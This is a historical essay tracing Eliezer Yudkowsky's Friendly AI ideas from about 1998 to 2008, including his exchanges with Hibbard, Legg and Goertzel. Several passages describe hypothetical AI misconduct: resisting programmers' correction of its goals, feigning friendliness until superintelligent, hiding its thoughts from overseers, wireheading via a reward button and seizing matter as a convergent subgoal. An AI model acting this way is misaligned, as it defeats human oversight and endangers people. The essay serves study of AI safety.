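Yudkowsky also wanted to prepare for the worst case. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, but an engineer designing the bridge for the expected traffic should plan for ten times that, most of it heavy trucks. Like the engineer, he assumed the harder conditions: the AI would rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, have its own nanotechnology and be able to hide its thoughts. He also assumed that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical mistakes but would still have to avoid any irreversible error on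 the first attempt.

### Neither rebellious nor kind by nature

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A person would want to punch back, but a young AI would notice that a fist had hit its nose and might decide to stand somewhere else next time. To think of punching back, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to hurt it, that people attack less when they expect retaliation, and that retaliating would serve its own goals. Humans skip this reasoning because evolution gave them an instinct to retaliate. Yudkowsky argued that an instinct is a complicated mechanism and would not appear in a program by itself.

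People often replied that a clever AI would see that retaliation was useful and give itself an instinct to retaliate. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would gain almost nothing. A fast computer can repeat a short chain of reasoning in an instant, so he put the saving from having an instinct at 1 per cent or less. The instinct would also sometimes make the AI retaliate when doing so damaged its goals. Since the AI would judge the change by its existing goals, it would decide against it.

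He explained selfishness the same way. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so people's goals centre on themselves. In his view, selfishness is "something that's added to a mind", so an AI without it has nothing to suppress and no reason to resent helping others. He therefore dismissed the rebellious robots of science fiction. He wrote that an AI might still try to exterminate humanity, but it would not make speeches about how humanity's time was over.

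By the same reasoning, an AI would not be naturally kind. Yudkowsky described a traffic-control AI that values only fast journeys and starts running over pedestrians, because nothing in its goals counts against it. He accepted that any intelligent AI would cooperate with people who could help or hurt it, even if its ultimate goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake or to exterminate humanity. But it would no longer have that reason to cooperate once it was powerful enough to do without people, so its designers would have to build in any friendliness that was to last beyond that point.

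In December 1998, Yudkowsky called Bostrom's plan to give superintelligences strong moral drives "exactly the wrong answer". By 2001, he agreed that programmers had to build in benevolence.

His argument from evolution works best for an AI written by hand, as he planned his to be. He thought breeding AIs through competition was unsafe, partly because it could recreate selfishness. In a footnote, he acknowledged that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, though it might just as easily burst into tears. The possibility that an AI could pick up such behavior from literature matters more now than he expected, because today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

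### What the AI should want

Yudkowsky called his working answer "volition-based Friendliness". The AI should try to fulfil people's requests, and should not cause pain, death or changes to their minds and bodies against their will. In arguing against Bostrom, he had described an AI that keeps people alive forever while they scream to be changed. A volition-based AI would let them change, or die if they chose to.

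He imagined a superintelligence that might one day serve as the operating system for all the matter in human space. Under this "Sysop", killing someone without permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. He knew the details were hard. When he quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* about a society that forbids intervention without consent, he inserted "defined how?" after "consent".

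Yudkowsky did not think the programmers had to settle such questions in advance. He divided the work into "Friendship content" (making particular decisions correctly), "Friendship acquisition" (learning to make them), and "Friendship structure" (wanting to learn). He thought only structure posed a problem not found in other AI research. An AI that wanted to be Friendly could correct mistakes in its content, but no list of rules could make an AI Friendly if it lacked that desire.

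### One goal at the top

The design distinguishes "supergoals", which the AI values for their own sake, from "subgoals", which it values only as means. In what Yudkowsky called a "cleanly Friendly" goal system, Friendliness is the only supergoal. The AI values every other goal because it predicts that the goal will lead to Friendliness.

Suppose that acting in a Friendly way towards a certain user is worth 100, and the AI thinks that answering his question has a 90 per cent chance of achieving this. Answering is then worth 90. If a faster search program would raise the chance of finding an answer by 50 percentage points, getting that program is worth 45. Now the AI learns that the user wants the answer in order to poison a reservoir. Answering no longer leads to Friendliness, so both values disappear at once. Because the AI valued answering only as a way of being Friendly, it does not have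 to weigh one against the other.

Yudkowsky warned programmers against the shortcut of making self-improvement a second supergoal, which may tempt them if they want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself. He told them to ask why they want it to improve. Their reason is that a more capable Friendly AI could help people more, and if they give the AI that reason, it will improve itself only as long as doing so helps people.

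In 1998 and 1999 he had also wanted every goal to have a reason behind it, and had tried to do without a built-in final goal. He now accepted a final goal, but had to avoid making a mistaken version of it permanent.

### Goals that the AI treats as guesses

An AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to resist correction. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI with three supergoals whose programmers want to delete the third. Stopping them serves its present supergoals better, because its future self will then pursue all three instead of only two. Bostrom's RatioBot would have had the same kind of reason to leave its list of values alone.

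Yudkowsky's solution was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a guess, probably a close one, about something outside itself. Its goal is whatever Friendliness really is, so it treats what the programmers tell it as evidence about that goal, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

He worked out how strong this evidence could be. Suppose the AI is 90 per cent sure that some action is Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is Friendly in 90,000 and unFriendly in 10,000. The AI expects a programmer to object in 9,000 of the unFriendly worlds, and to object by mistake in only 9 of the Friendly ones. If she objects, the probability that the action is unFriendly is:

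9,000 / (9,000 + 9) = 99.9 per cent

A single remark has reversed the AI's opinion, because the AI believes that programmers hardly ever object to a Friendly action.

The AI also has a reason to want such remarks. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has only an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of being Friendly. Programmers' remarks can raise that chance by improving the description, so the AI loses something if it shuts the programmers out. It needs no separate command to obey, because accepting correction helps it reach its goal.

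Yudkowsky illustrated the alternatives with a series of comic conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he protests, it refuses to change its goal because doing so would lead to fewer copies. A version patched to care about his satisfaction offers to rewire his brain to make him satisfied. A better version accepts the correction, but it has transformed the Midwest while they were talking. Only the last version asks him what he meant before it acts, because it has been wrong before and a short delay would do little harm.

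This arrangement depends on the AI trusting its programmers. At first, it believes they are reliable mainly because they have said so, which Yudkowsky admitted was circular. But it can check their record. If they claim to be 99 per cent sure of each of a hundred statements and five turn out to be false, it should start to read "99 per cent" as 95. If it catches them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it may have to doubt nearly everything they have taught it. Yudkowsky therefore told programmers never to exaggerate or lie to the AI, even to make it safer.

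The AI also has a reason to listen to the programmers only while it thinks they know something about Friendliness that it does not. Yudkowsky intended it to outgrow them eventually. By then it must understand correctly what "Friendliness" refers to. Otherwise it will become more and more confident about the wrong goal, and may stop listening when people most need to correct it.

### Seeing the programmers' mistakes as mistakes

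Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would act rightly even if all its programmers were wrong about what was right. He therefore proposed "shaper/anchor semantics", a design in which the AI considers the causes, or "shapers", of people's moral judgements. If a programmer is secretly ashamed of a rule she has written, the rule conflicts with what the programmers have said about how to make good decisions, and the AI can treat that conflict as a reason to doubt the rule.

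"Causal validity semantics" extends this scrutiny to the AI's own code. The AI examines how each part of itself came to be there and whether that was a good way to add it. Suppose a programmer means to write "prevent involuntary pain" but leaves out "involuntary". An AI that takes its code as the definition of its goal will stop people from running marathons, but one with causal validity semantics can trace the line back to a typing mistake and repair it. Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI treats a line of code as just evidence that a programmer thought it should have that line. Writing a craving for ice cream into the program should have no more effect than suggesting one at the console.

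Yudkowsky's most ambitious idea was to make the AI care from the beginning about correcting its makers' errors. This answers part of the problem Bostrom's 1998 proposal left open, that a superintelligence might understand its makers perfectly and not care.

But the AI still needs a standard for telling errors from legitimate choices, and the programmers have to supply the first version. If they get it wrong, the AI will look for errors using a faulty standard. Yudkowsky conceded that some circularity might be unavoidable, and that the AI would need some correct content to start from. He hoped that, beyond this minimum, different teams would arrive at the same Friendly AI. This requires people's moral judgements to converge once corrected for mistakes. He thought it reasonable to hope for a large degree of convergence but had not shown that it would happen.

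### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

To show how a goal could go wrong, Yudkowsky imagined somebody asking an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. More computing power would help, so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026.

This can happen if the programmers make solving the problem the AI's only supergoal. Suppose a proof is worth 100 to the AI, and its existing computers give it a 99 per cent chance of finding one. Converting the solar system into computers would raise the chance to 99.9 per cent. The expected value rises from 99 to 99.9, and the deaths of six billion people don't lower it, because the AI's goals don't refer to them. The AI therefore prefers the conversion, however small the gain.

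The programmers also wanted the proof for the sake of other things, such as knowledge that living people could enjoy. When they copied the wish into the AI as a supergoal, they left out the reasons that limited it. A Friendly AI would treat the proof as a subgoal of helping the person who asked for it, who must be alive to receive it.

An AI with the right supergoal could cause the same disaster if it did not look far enough ahead. Yudkowsky suggested quick checks to catch this, such as having the AI estimate how many grams of matter an action would affect and think much harder about any action that affected a lot. He also expected many small blunders in the laboratory before any catastrophic one, and thought that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would also realize that people would object.

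That is a fair answer for an AI that wants to avoid harm, since it will learn from its mistakes, but it doesn't help with an AI that has the wrong supergoal. Yudkowsky himself wrote that a mature AI whose Friendliness had failed would probably pretend to be Friendly until it reached superintelligence. Such an AI could have a spotless record in the laboratory.

He also explained in general terms why the danger does not depend on mathematics. Some subgoals are "convergent", meaning that they serve many different supergoals. Whatever an AI's goals are, it will usually achieve them better if it becomes more capable, survives and keeps those goals. If more matter or computing power would help even slightly, acquiring them becomes a subgoal too. Bostrom had touched on this in a 1999 remark about an AI that was slightly better off with our atoms. Yudkowsky now listed converting human bodies into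 computing material among the convergent subgoals that designers had to avoid.

He noted exceptions, such as an AI that wants only to bring about a single irreversible event and has no reason to survive once it has happened. He also denied that convergence was a "killer problem" for Friendly AI, because an AI that values human life will not pursue a useful subgoal if doing so would kill people. But convergence does mean that a superintelligence can be lethal without any hostile goal if its goals don't take people into account.

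### Safeguards that the AI would accept

Yudkowsky still rejected Asimov's laws. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code could remove any restraint it disagreed with, so "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He wanted programmers and AI to reach the same decisions about safety, which he called "unity of will". He reasoned that an AI with no vanity or self-interest should see that any new and untested mind, including its own, needs safeguards.

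His main example was a rule that the AI must never hide its thoughts from its programmers. A young AI can work out why it should follow this rule. If a later version of itself decides that hiding its thoughts is justified, that version is more likely to have gone wrong than to be right. So the young AI should help build safeguards that the later version could not defeat.

One such safeguard was a "flight recorder" that would log every input to the AI, so that people could reconstruct any moment of its past and search for when it decided to deceive them. Yudkowsky doubted that the institute could afford one, so he suggested a cheaper version that would copy the AI's thoughts, in readable form, to storage that the AI could not alter. This would work only if the intention to deceive appeared in this record before the AI had learned to disguise it.

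### Hibbard's proposal to teach machines happiness

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard published a simpler proposal in his 2001 article *Super-intelligent machines*. He wanted intelligent machines to have "unconditional love for all humans" as their main emotion. People would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result of this training permanently into more intelligent machines, which would feel rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy.

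Yudkowsky later objected that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than people do, and that this system would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a smile. He accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason".

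In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had confused telling two things apart with knowing which to value. A superintelligence could easily distinguish a molecular picture from a human face, but it would value whatever its training had led it to count as a smile. Since its training examples would contain no molecular pictures, they would fit a concept that includes such pictures just as well as one that excludes them.

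Even for very small images, labeled examples leave many possibilities open. A black-and-white image with four pixels can take 2⁴ = 16 forms, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort the forms into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the forms, the other six can be sorted in 2⁶ = 64 ways, all consistent with the labels. Yudkowsky's own example was an image 256 pixels on a side, for which the number of ways to sort the forms is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

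He also told a story, which he admitted might not be true, about army researchers who trained a program to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It passed their tests but failed the Pentagon's. The program had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

Counting concepts shows only that a learner could go wrong. The concept it chooses depends on how it generalises, and Hibbard could hope for a learner that generalises as people do. Yudkowsky's stronger objection applies even if the machine learns exactly what a human smile is. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them.

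In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would refine the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. A reader of *Magical Categories* added that such a machine, while weak, would gain little from its programmers' smiles compared with what it could manufacture later, so it would behave well mainly to deceive them.

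Hibbard's plan and *Creating Friendly AI* both rely on a machine learning what people value from what people show it. Hibbard wanted to make the result permanent, while Yudkowsky's AI would keep treating it as a guess and ask when it was unsure. This is an advantage, but his design is still partly open to his own objection, because an AI asks about a case only if it recognises the case as doubtful. An AI that had learned the wrong concept might be quite sure that a molecular smiley face counted.

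### The strategy that survived

Since 1999 Yudkowsky had come to believe that an AI would care about people only if its designers made it care, and that a mistake could kill everyone, but he did not change his plans accordingly.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalled that he had originally wanted any kind of superintelligence, by any method that might work, preferably all of them at once. Friendly AI became one more item on the list. He still felt that time was short, and he never told himself that he did not know how to build such a machine or that the project was not ready for coding to start.

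The design may have made this haste look safer. Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors, but he also described an AI that would find and correct them. Anyone who trusted that description had less reason to wait until the philosophy was finished. The contents list of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus sign.

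He also still favored openness and associated scientific secrecy with villains. The institute published the whole design and asked for comments. He had not yet read about the physicist Leo Szilard, who had argued with Enrico Fermi before the Manhattan Project about whether to keep dangerous nuclear physics results secret.

He also had not given up hope that a superintelligence would discover moral truth for itself. *Creating Friendly AI* lists the discovery of objective morality among the events that might lead an AI to abandon what its programmers had taught it. By his later account, he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". Even in 2002 he was not sure that his 1997 plan would have failed.

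## 2002–2003: The break, when the old plan came to look fatal

Yudkowsky lost his remaining doubt in late 2002, while trying to write a science-fiction story. He had spent months that year on a general theory of intelligence, and the story gave him an idea that the theory lacked. He described this in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), but warned that he was no longer sure of the order of events or even the years.

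### A third example

Yudkowsky set out the theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter for a book on AI. It divided the workings of a mind into five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Members of the SL4 list were discussing a draft by 8 April 2002. Yudkowsky later said he changed his mind less than four months after finishing the chapter. If he meant the April draft, that would put the change in the summer, a little earlier than the "late 2002" he gave elsewhere.

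While he was writing, Yudkowsky thought hard about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. Like Vinge, he contrasted evolution's blind trials with people's ability to test ideas in their heads. In *Patterns and intelligence*, a reply to Goertzel, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that evolution can be applied to any problem but usually solves only a tiny fraction of the cases, and that it can't do many of the things human intelligence does. In 2008 he still thought the contrast was important, but he said that with only two examples he had noticed mainly how they differed, like someone who divides all fruit into apples and strawberries.

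Emil Gilliam, who read the draft online, asked whether Yudkowsky was staying too close to the human model. Yudkowsky knew that evolution had put the human mind together haphazardly, and he didn't want to copy it. But he had described five levels in human thinking and proposed no others for an AI. He replied that the alternative, which he called a "Completely Alien Mind Design", was probably too difficult because engineers wouldn't understand something so alien while building it. By 2008 he regarded this as an excuse. He wrote that people who don't understand flight will suppose a flying machine needs feathers, although many kinds can be built by people who do.

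The story involved an imaginary physical effect that reaches back in time to guarantee some outcome. Because it was fiction, he felt free to work out the logic. If C has to happen, then B, which leads to C, must happen earlier, and A must happen before that. Say the effect guarantees that a locked door will be open at noon. Somebody must then unlock it during the morning, so somebody must first find the key. Nobody planned this sequence, though an onlooker might think someone had.

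Yudkowsky's third example was neither alive nor able to think, but like natural selection and human intelligence, it narrowed the future to a small part of what could have happened. He called anything with this effect an optimization process. For instance, a shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, and a person who sorts the pack leaves it in one of them.

Many AI researchers already defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which sounds much the same. Yudkowsky thought the word "goal" had misled him because it made him imagine a person who wants something, along with everything else such a person can do.

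### The same machinery with a different goal

He now pictured an AI as a machine with two main parts. A model predicts what will happen if the machine takes each possible action, and a utility function gives every outcome a score. The machine takes the action with the highest expected score.

Suppose a machine has to decide where to send a shipment of steel. The table lists its options and each option's expected score under two utility functions.

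| Action | What the model predicts | Score if the function counts beds | Score if it counts paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the steel to a hospital-bed factory | 90 per cent chance of 100 beds | 90 | 0 |
| Send the steel to a paperclip factory | 80 per cent chance of 50,000 paperclips | 0 | 40,000 |

A programmer who swaps one function for the other changes the machine's choice but not its model. Better predictions would help the machine equally with either function, and no part of it checks whether beds or paperclips are worth having. Yudkowsky concluded that such a machine, given the right function, "would steer the future anywhere". Bostrom later named a similar claim the orthogonality thesis.

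Bostrom's 1999 RatioBot was almost the same machine. Yudkowsky objected at the time that human minds don't work that way. By late 2002 he had stopped using the human mind as his starting point, so the objection no longer applied.

Yudkowsky found that it made no sense to describe the effect in his story as wise enough to judge its own goals. A more powerful version would make the open door more certain, but it could not become wise enough to wonder whether the door ought to be open. People who expect a superintelligence to be good often say that it would have this wisdom, which sounds reasonable if they are picturing a person, who has many desires and can use some of them to criticise others.

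The steel machine is more like a real AI, and greater intelligence doesn't give it better goals either. If it learns that its programmers typed "paperclips" when they meant "beds", it adds that fact to its model of the world, which may help it predict that they will try to switch it off. The scores don't change, because the function counts only paperclips. Discovering a moral truth wouldn't change them either, for the same reason. The programmers could have made their intentions part of the goal, as Yudkowsky had tried to do in *Creating Friendly AI*, but they would have had to do so deliberately.

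They could also add a part that evaluates goals, but it would need a standard to evaluate them by. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrated the difficulty with the made-up word "flongy". You can't say which definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier until the word means something. Asking how you would define wisdom if you were wiser raises the same problem. He thought you could instead ask how a person would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, and then let that improved person define it again, but the process has to start from her current judgement.

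Some readers rejected this view of intelligence. In the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader named Roko objected that not all minds are optimization processes, and that he had seen no evidence that minds become such processes by redesigning themselves. He described a program that alternates between outputting A and B forever. If A and B are the only states of the world, no ranking of them explains why the program keeps switching. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, suggested a function that gives 1 to the alternating sequence and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that if a function can rank whole histories, every possible agent maximises something, so calling an agent a maximiser gives no information about it.

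Yudkowsky agreed that not all minds are good optimizers and that humans don't maximise expected utility, but he still held that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. To show this, he needed only one possible machine that is highly intelligent but lacks good goals. Roko's doubts matter more to the prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone by default, because that prediction also requires that the AIs people are likely to build will push hard towards some particular outcome.

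### What the 1997 design would have done

In 2001 Yudkowsky had still treated Friendly AI as a precaution, because he was not sure that a superintelligence could pursue a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Now he reconsidered what his old interim goal system would have done. He decided that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, roughly by turning everything within its reach into "generic tools", such as "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

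He did not spell out the steps, but they are easy to reconstruct. The interim system has the AI act as if some unknown goal, G, has value. Suppose the AI is considering a hundred candidates for G and gives each a 1 per cent chance. If it uses energy on one of them now, it has a 1 per cent chance of using it well, whereas if it stores the energy until it knows what G is, it can use it for G. Storing is therefore better as long as the AI thinks it has more than a 1 per cent chance of finding out. Extra energy, matter and computers would also be useful for nearly all the candidates.

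So the AI collects resources and waits. If there is no G to find, it may keep collecting forever, because it stops only if it becomes certain that nothing has value.

A system without final goals can still gather means because its designers have told it to prefer whatever would help with an unknown goal. This instruction ranks outcomes by how well equipped the AI is in each, so it is in effect a utility function, although Yudkowsky did not see it that way in 1998. Hibbard objected to the idea of a mind that derives its own values. In *SIAI critique*, his index of a 2003 debate with the institute, he summarized his objection as "values can only be derived from values".

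The AI might have kept people alive in case they turned out to matter, a kind of "moral insurance policy" that Bostrom had suggested in 1998. This makes sense for anyone who thinks human life is probably good, but an AI with a truly blank slate has no more reason to suspect that people are good than that they are bad. Those possibilities cancel out, and the AI would still have a use for people's atoms. Yudkowsky did plan to give the AI provisional rules against doing harm, but he had expected them to dissolve once it became superintelligent.

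He thought the old design was barely coherent enough to have a definite result, so his verdict was an estimate. In 1998 he had accepted that a superintelligence might use people for spare atoms if that was the right thing to do. Now he expected it to kill them without achieving anything, and he was ashamed to have missed this for "six damned years".

### How small is the target?

If a powerful AI can pursue any goal, people's survival depends on which goal it has. Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he used to tell other people who wanted to build AI how few of the possible designs would turn out well. They would ask how he could be sure that they wouldn't win the lottery.

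A toy calculation shows how the target could be so small. Suppose a livable world needs ten features, including breathable air, a bearable temperature and some freedom to choose. An AI pursues a goal that ignores all of them, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving anyway. The chance that all ten survive is:

(1/10)¹⁰ = 1/10,000,000,000

That is one in ten billion. Getting most of the features right is not enough, because people in a pleasant climate with no air would still die.

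Yudkowsky described the same difficulty in 2004 by writing human values as a sum of 245 components, U₁ to U₂₄₅, a number meant only to illustrate the hundreds of drives in human psychology. An AI given rough versions of only the first ten would ignore the other 235, and might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Even if each component had a 99 per cent chance of reaching the AI intact, the chance that all 245 did would be about 8.5 per cent (0.99²⁴⁵).

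A critic can object that multiplying the chances is correct only if the features survive or fail independently. If the ten features always survived or failed together, the chance would be 1 in 10. Air, water and temperature depend on one another, so the true figure would lie between 1 in 10 and the product of the separate chances.

The one-in-ten-billion figure also applies only if nobody chose the goal with people in mind, but engineers choose goals deliberately and test the results. If this raised each feature's chance of surviving to 95 per cent, all ten would survive about 60 per cent of the time. Tim Tyler, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay around 2010, said that most arrangements of a Boeing 747's parts don't fly, but that this hardly matters when planning a flight. He also expected a range of better and worse futures, with no sharp line between success and failure.

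The 747 shows that people can hit a small target, but its designers understood flight and could learn from earlier crashes. Yudkowsky believed that nobody yet understood how to give an AI a safe goal, and that the first failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

Hibbard disputed the assumption of independence in May 2003. Yudkowsky had told him that an AI trained to value happy faces and voices would be satisfied with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and had called Hibbard's design "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that in an intelligent mind, simple values grow into rich ones. He gave the example of a baby, who loves its mother for touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and comes to value much more as it learns about her. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. If AIs develop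 in the same way, one that starts with a few good values will tend to acquire the others.

Hibbard's examples come from human brains, though, and evolution prepared babies to develop human attachments. Yudkowsky made a similar point about lists of commandments for AIs, saying they "only make sense if you're already a human". Hibbard had shown that simple values can become rich ones in people, but not that they would in a machine built differently.

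Ben Goertzel was not persuaded either. He later used the name "Scary Idea" for the institute's claim that advanced AI would very probably end the human race unless its builders had proved it safe. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never seen a clear logical argument for the claim. The small-target argument supplies only part of what he found missing. It gives a reason to expect disaster from a goal chosen blindly, but the risk from a carefully chosen goal depends on how much the builders understand.

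### "I'm not ready"

In August 2001, Yudkowsky's post *Milestones for GISAI* laid out the stages by which programmers would build a self-improving AI. Once the AI could rewrite itself in machine code, the programmers' work would become "more like teaching and less like programming". But in late 2002, Yudkowsky decided that he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet".

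He found this hard because people working towards human-level AI respected those who had code, or who at least promised to write some once they had money. Anyone who admitted they weren't ready lost status. Goertzel commented in 2008 that plenty of academics do theoretical AI research before writing any code, and that this wasn't very odd. Yudkowsky answered that the theorists he knew of no longer expected to build a general AI.

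Yudkowsky refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have made him feel important. He had never had a program to run, but this didn't comfort him, because he had fully intended to write one.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had always worn a seat belt because he knew he could die, but he had never really believed the Singularity could go wrong. He had thought that if humanity survived to reach it, the superintelligence would be too smart to be corrupted. He now saw that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his intentions or clever his arguments.

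This undid his March 1999 argument for building AI quickly even if it was likely to be hostile. If an AI built in ignorance has a one-in-a-million chance of sparing people, even a 30 per cent chance of surviving without it is far better.

Yudkowsky also stopped comparing his project with its rivals. He had taken comfort in being more careful than other builders, but he now thought even the best project available could kill everyone. He concluded that he should not go ahead until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

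Yudkowsky's messages from 2003 support this account. On 10 May he told Hibbard that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was "people doing it by accident". He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a working theory would have to be stated entirely in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses and the computations it can perform. He said he could not write guidelines that would keep a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them. So he dismissed arguments about whose values an AI should have as "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

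Hibbard wanted the public to demand regulation, because he expected governments and corporations to build AIs that served their own interests. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could force an unwilling programmer to create a Friendly AI, and that even a willing one would find it hard. On 29 May he complained that people with a democratic mandate lacked humility "in the face of Nature". He used much the same language in his essays five years later.

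Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence eventually. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on making humans more intelligent. He offered his ideas to anyone who would spend at least $100 million a year on it. But he thought too few people cared, and computers were getting faster in the meantime, so he kept working on the theory of Friendly AI. By 2008 he had still not started writing the AI's code.

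### Legg's objection

Shane Legg argued in 2008 that this caution would be self-defeating. He doubted that anyone could solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design to work on, and he expected solving it to take longer than building the first powerful AI. He thought a small group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and have no influence on the future. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about safety was "nuts". He therefore wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, even if that only meant replacing a machine that would almost certainly kill everyone with one that would "only probably kill us".

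Yudkowsky replied that nobody can add good behaviour to a finished AI as a separate part: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He also thought builders who kept watching their rivals would never see how hard the problem was. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, compared a safe design to a key 150 bits long. Someone who has the first 100 bits and finds ten more at the last minute still has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) combinations left to try.

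Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely hurried precautions were to work, as some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose the careful project has a 5 per cent chance of finishing first and a 90 per cent chance of producing a safe AI if it does, so its chance of saving everyone is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5 per cent. Suppose a faster project has a 40 per cent chance of finishing first. If its hurried precautions work 20 per cent of the time, its chance of saving everyone is 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 per cent, and Legg is right. If they work one time in a million, its chance is practically zero, and Yudkowsky is right. The two projects have the same chance if hurried precautions work about 11 per cent of the time.

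The answer therefore depends on how small the target is and how much a little extra care helps. Yudkowsky's advice to ignore rivals may help a researcher think clearly, but it doesn't reduce the danger that a rival finishes first. Legg told Nesov that nature "kills you just the same" if somebody else launches the first powerful AI, however committed you are to Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky hoped that careless rivals would fail, because he thought anyone capable enough to build a superintelligence would also notice the danger and stop, as he had. He admitted that he was "generalizing from one data point", and called this hope the last thread on which humanity's fate hung. The argument resembles his old belief that enough intelligence leads to right action, though he now applied it only to human researchers. A later commenter pointed out that intelligent people may accept risks to others, as oil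 executives do, or may work for institutions that push them to. In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind, a company that set out to build general AI.

List member Samantha Atkins asked whether any human could be completely certain that a design was safe. Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect certainty. He wanted a precise definition of Friendliness and a mathematical proof that the AI had this property at the start, assuming the computer chips worked correctly. The proof would also have to cover what the AI would try to preserve when it modified itself.

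### What he wanted by 2004

By May 2004 Yudkowsky had a new proposal for what a Friendly AI should do. The AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A follows his request but doesn't give him what he wants. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, though he tells himself that he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a person who doesn't hate anyone. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

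"Coherent" meant that the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. He first suggested the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Within two days he had doubts about building such rules in from the start, and he warned that he might abandon the whole idea in 2005.

The AI would first use this procedure to find out what should replace the procedure itself. Humanity might prefer a different one, or no AI at all, so the programmers would not have to get everything right, but they would have to get enough right for the question to make sense. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he wrote, though in 1999 he had claimed to do just that.

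He still didn't think programmers should dictate the answers. If he wrote down ten rights for the AI to protect, he expected to get at least three wrong. He had given much the same reason in 1998 for leaving morality to the superintelligence, but back then he expected it to find the answers in the nature of reality. Now he thought it would have to get them from people, because their sense of right and wrong "isn't recorded anywhere else".

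This made the result depend on what people are like. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. To guard against a terrible outcome, he considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the AI's predicted result and answer only yes or no, so that the programmers could refuse to go ahead without being able to adjust the result to suit themselves.

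He thought it was harder to design an AI that would keep its goal fixed as it rewrote itself, and would not automatically wipe out humanity, than to choose the goal. If people tried to teach an AI by pressing a reward button whenever it pleased them, for example, it might cover the solar system with ever larger numbers recording its total reward. Faster computers would make it easier to build an AI by trial and error, but would not help anyone make it Friendly. As things stood, he wrote, the Earth was "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces" at an unknown date.

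## 2008 and after: How the change was retold, and what the records show

Most accounts of Yudkowsky's reversal rest on twelve posts he wrote for the group blog Overcoming Bias between 15 September and 5 October 2008. He was teaching readers how to reason and used his own past as a cautionary example. The series now appears on the website LessWrong as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, and Yudkowsky (2017) introduces it there as an "in-depth illustration of the dynamics of irrational belief".

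Yudkowsky told the story through former selves labeled by year. "Eliezer1997" designs the dangerous AI, "Eliezer2000" has the first doubt, and "Eliezer2001" fails to draw the conclusion. These labels make the story look more precisely dated than it is. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admitted that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. The mailing-list archives could have settled some of this, but he couldn't stand reading his old writing.

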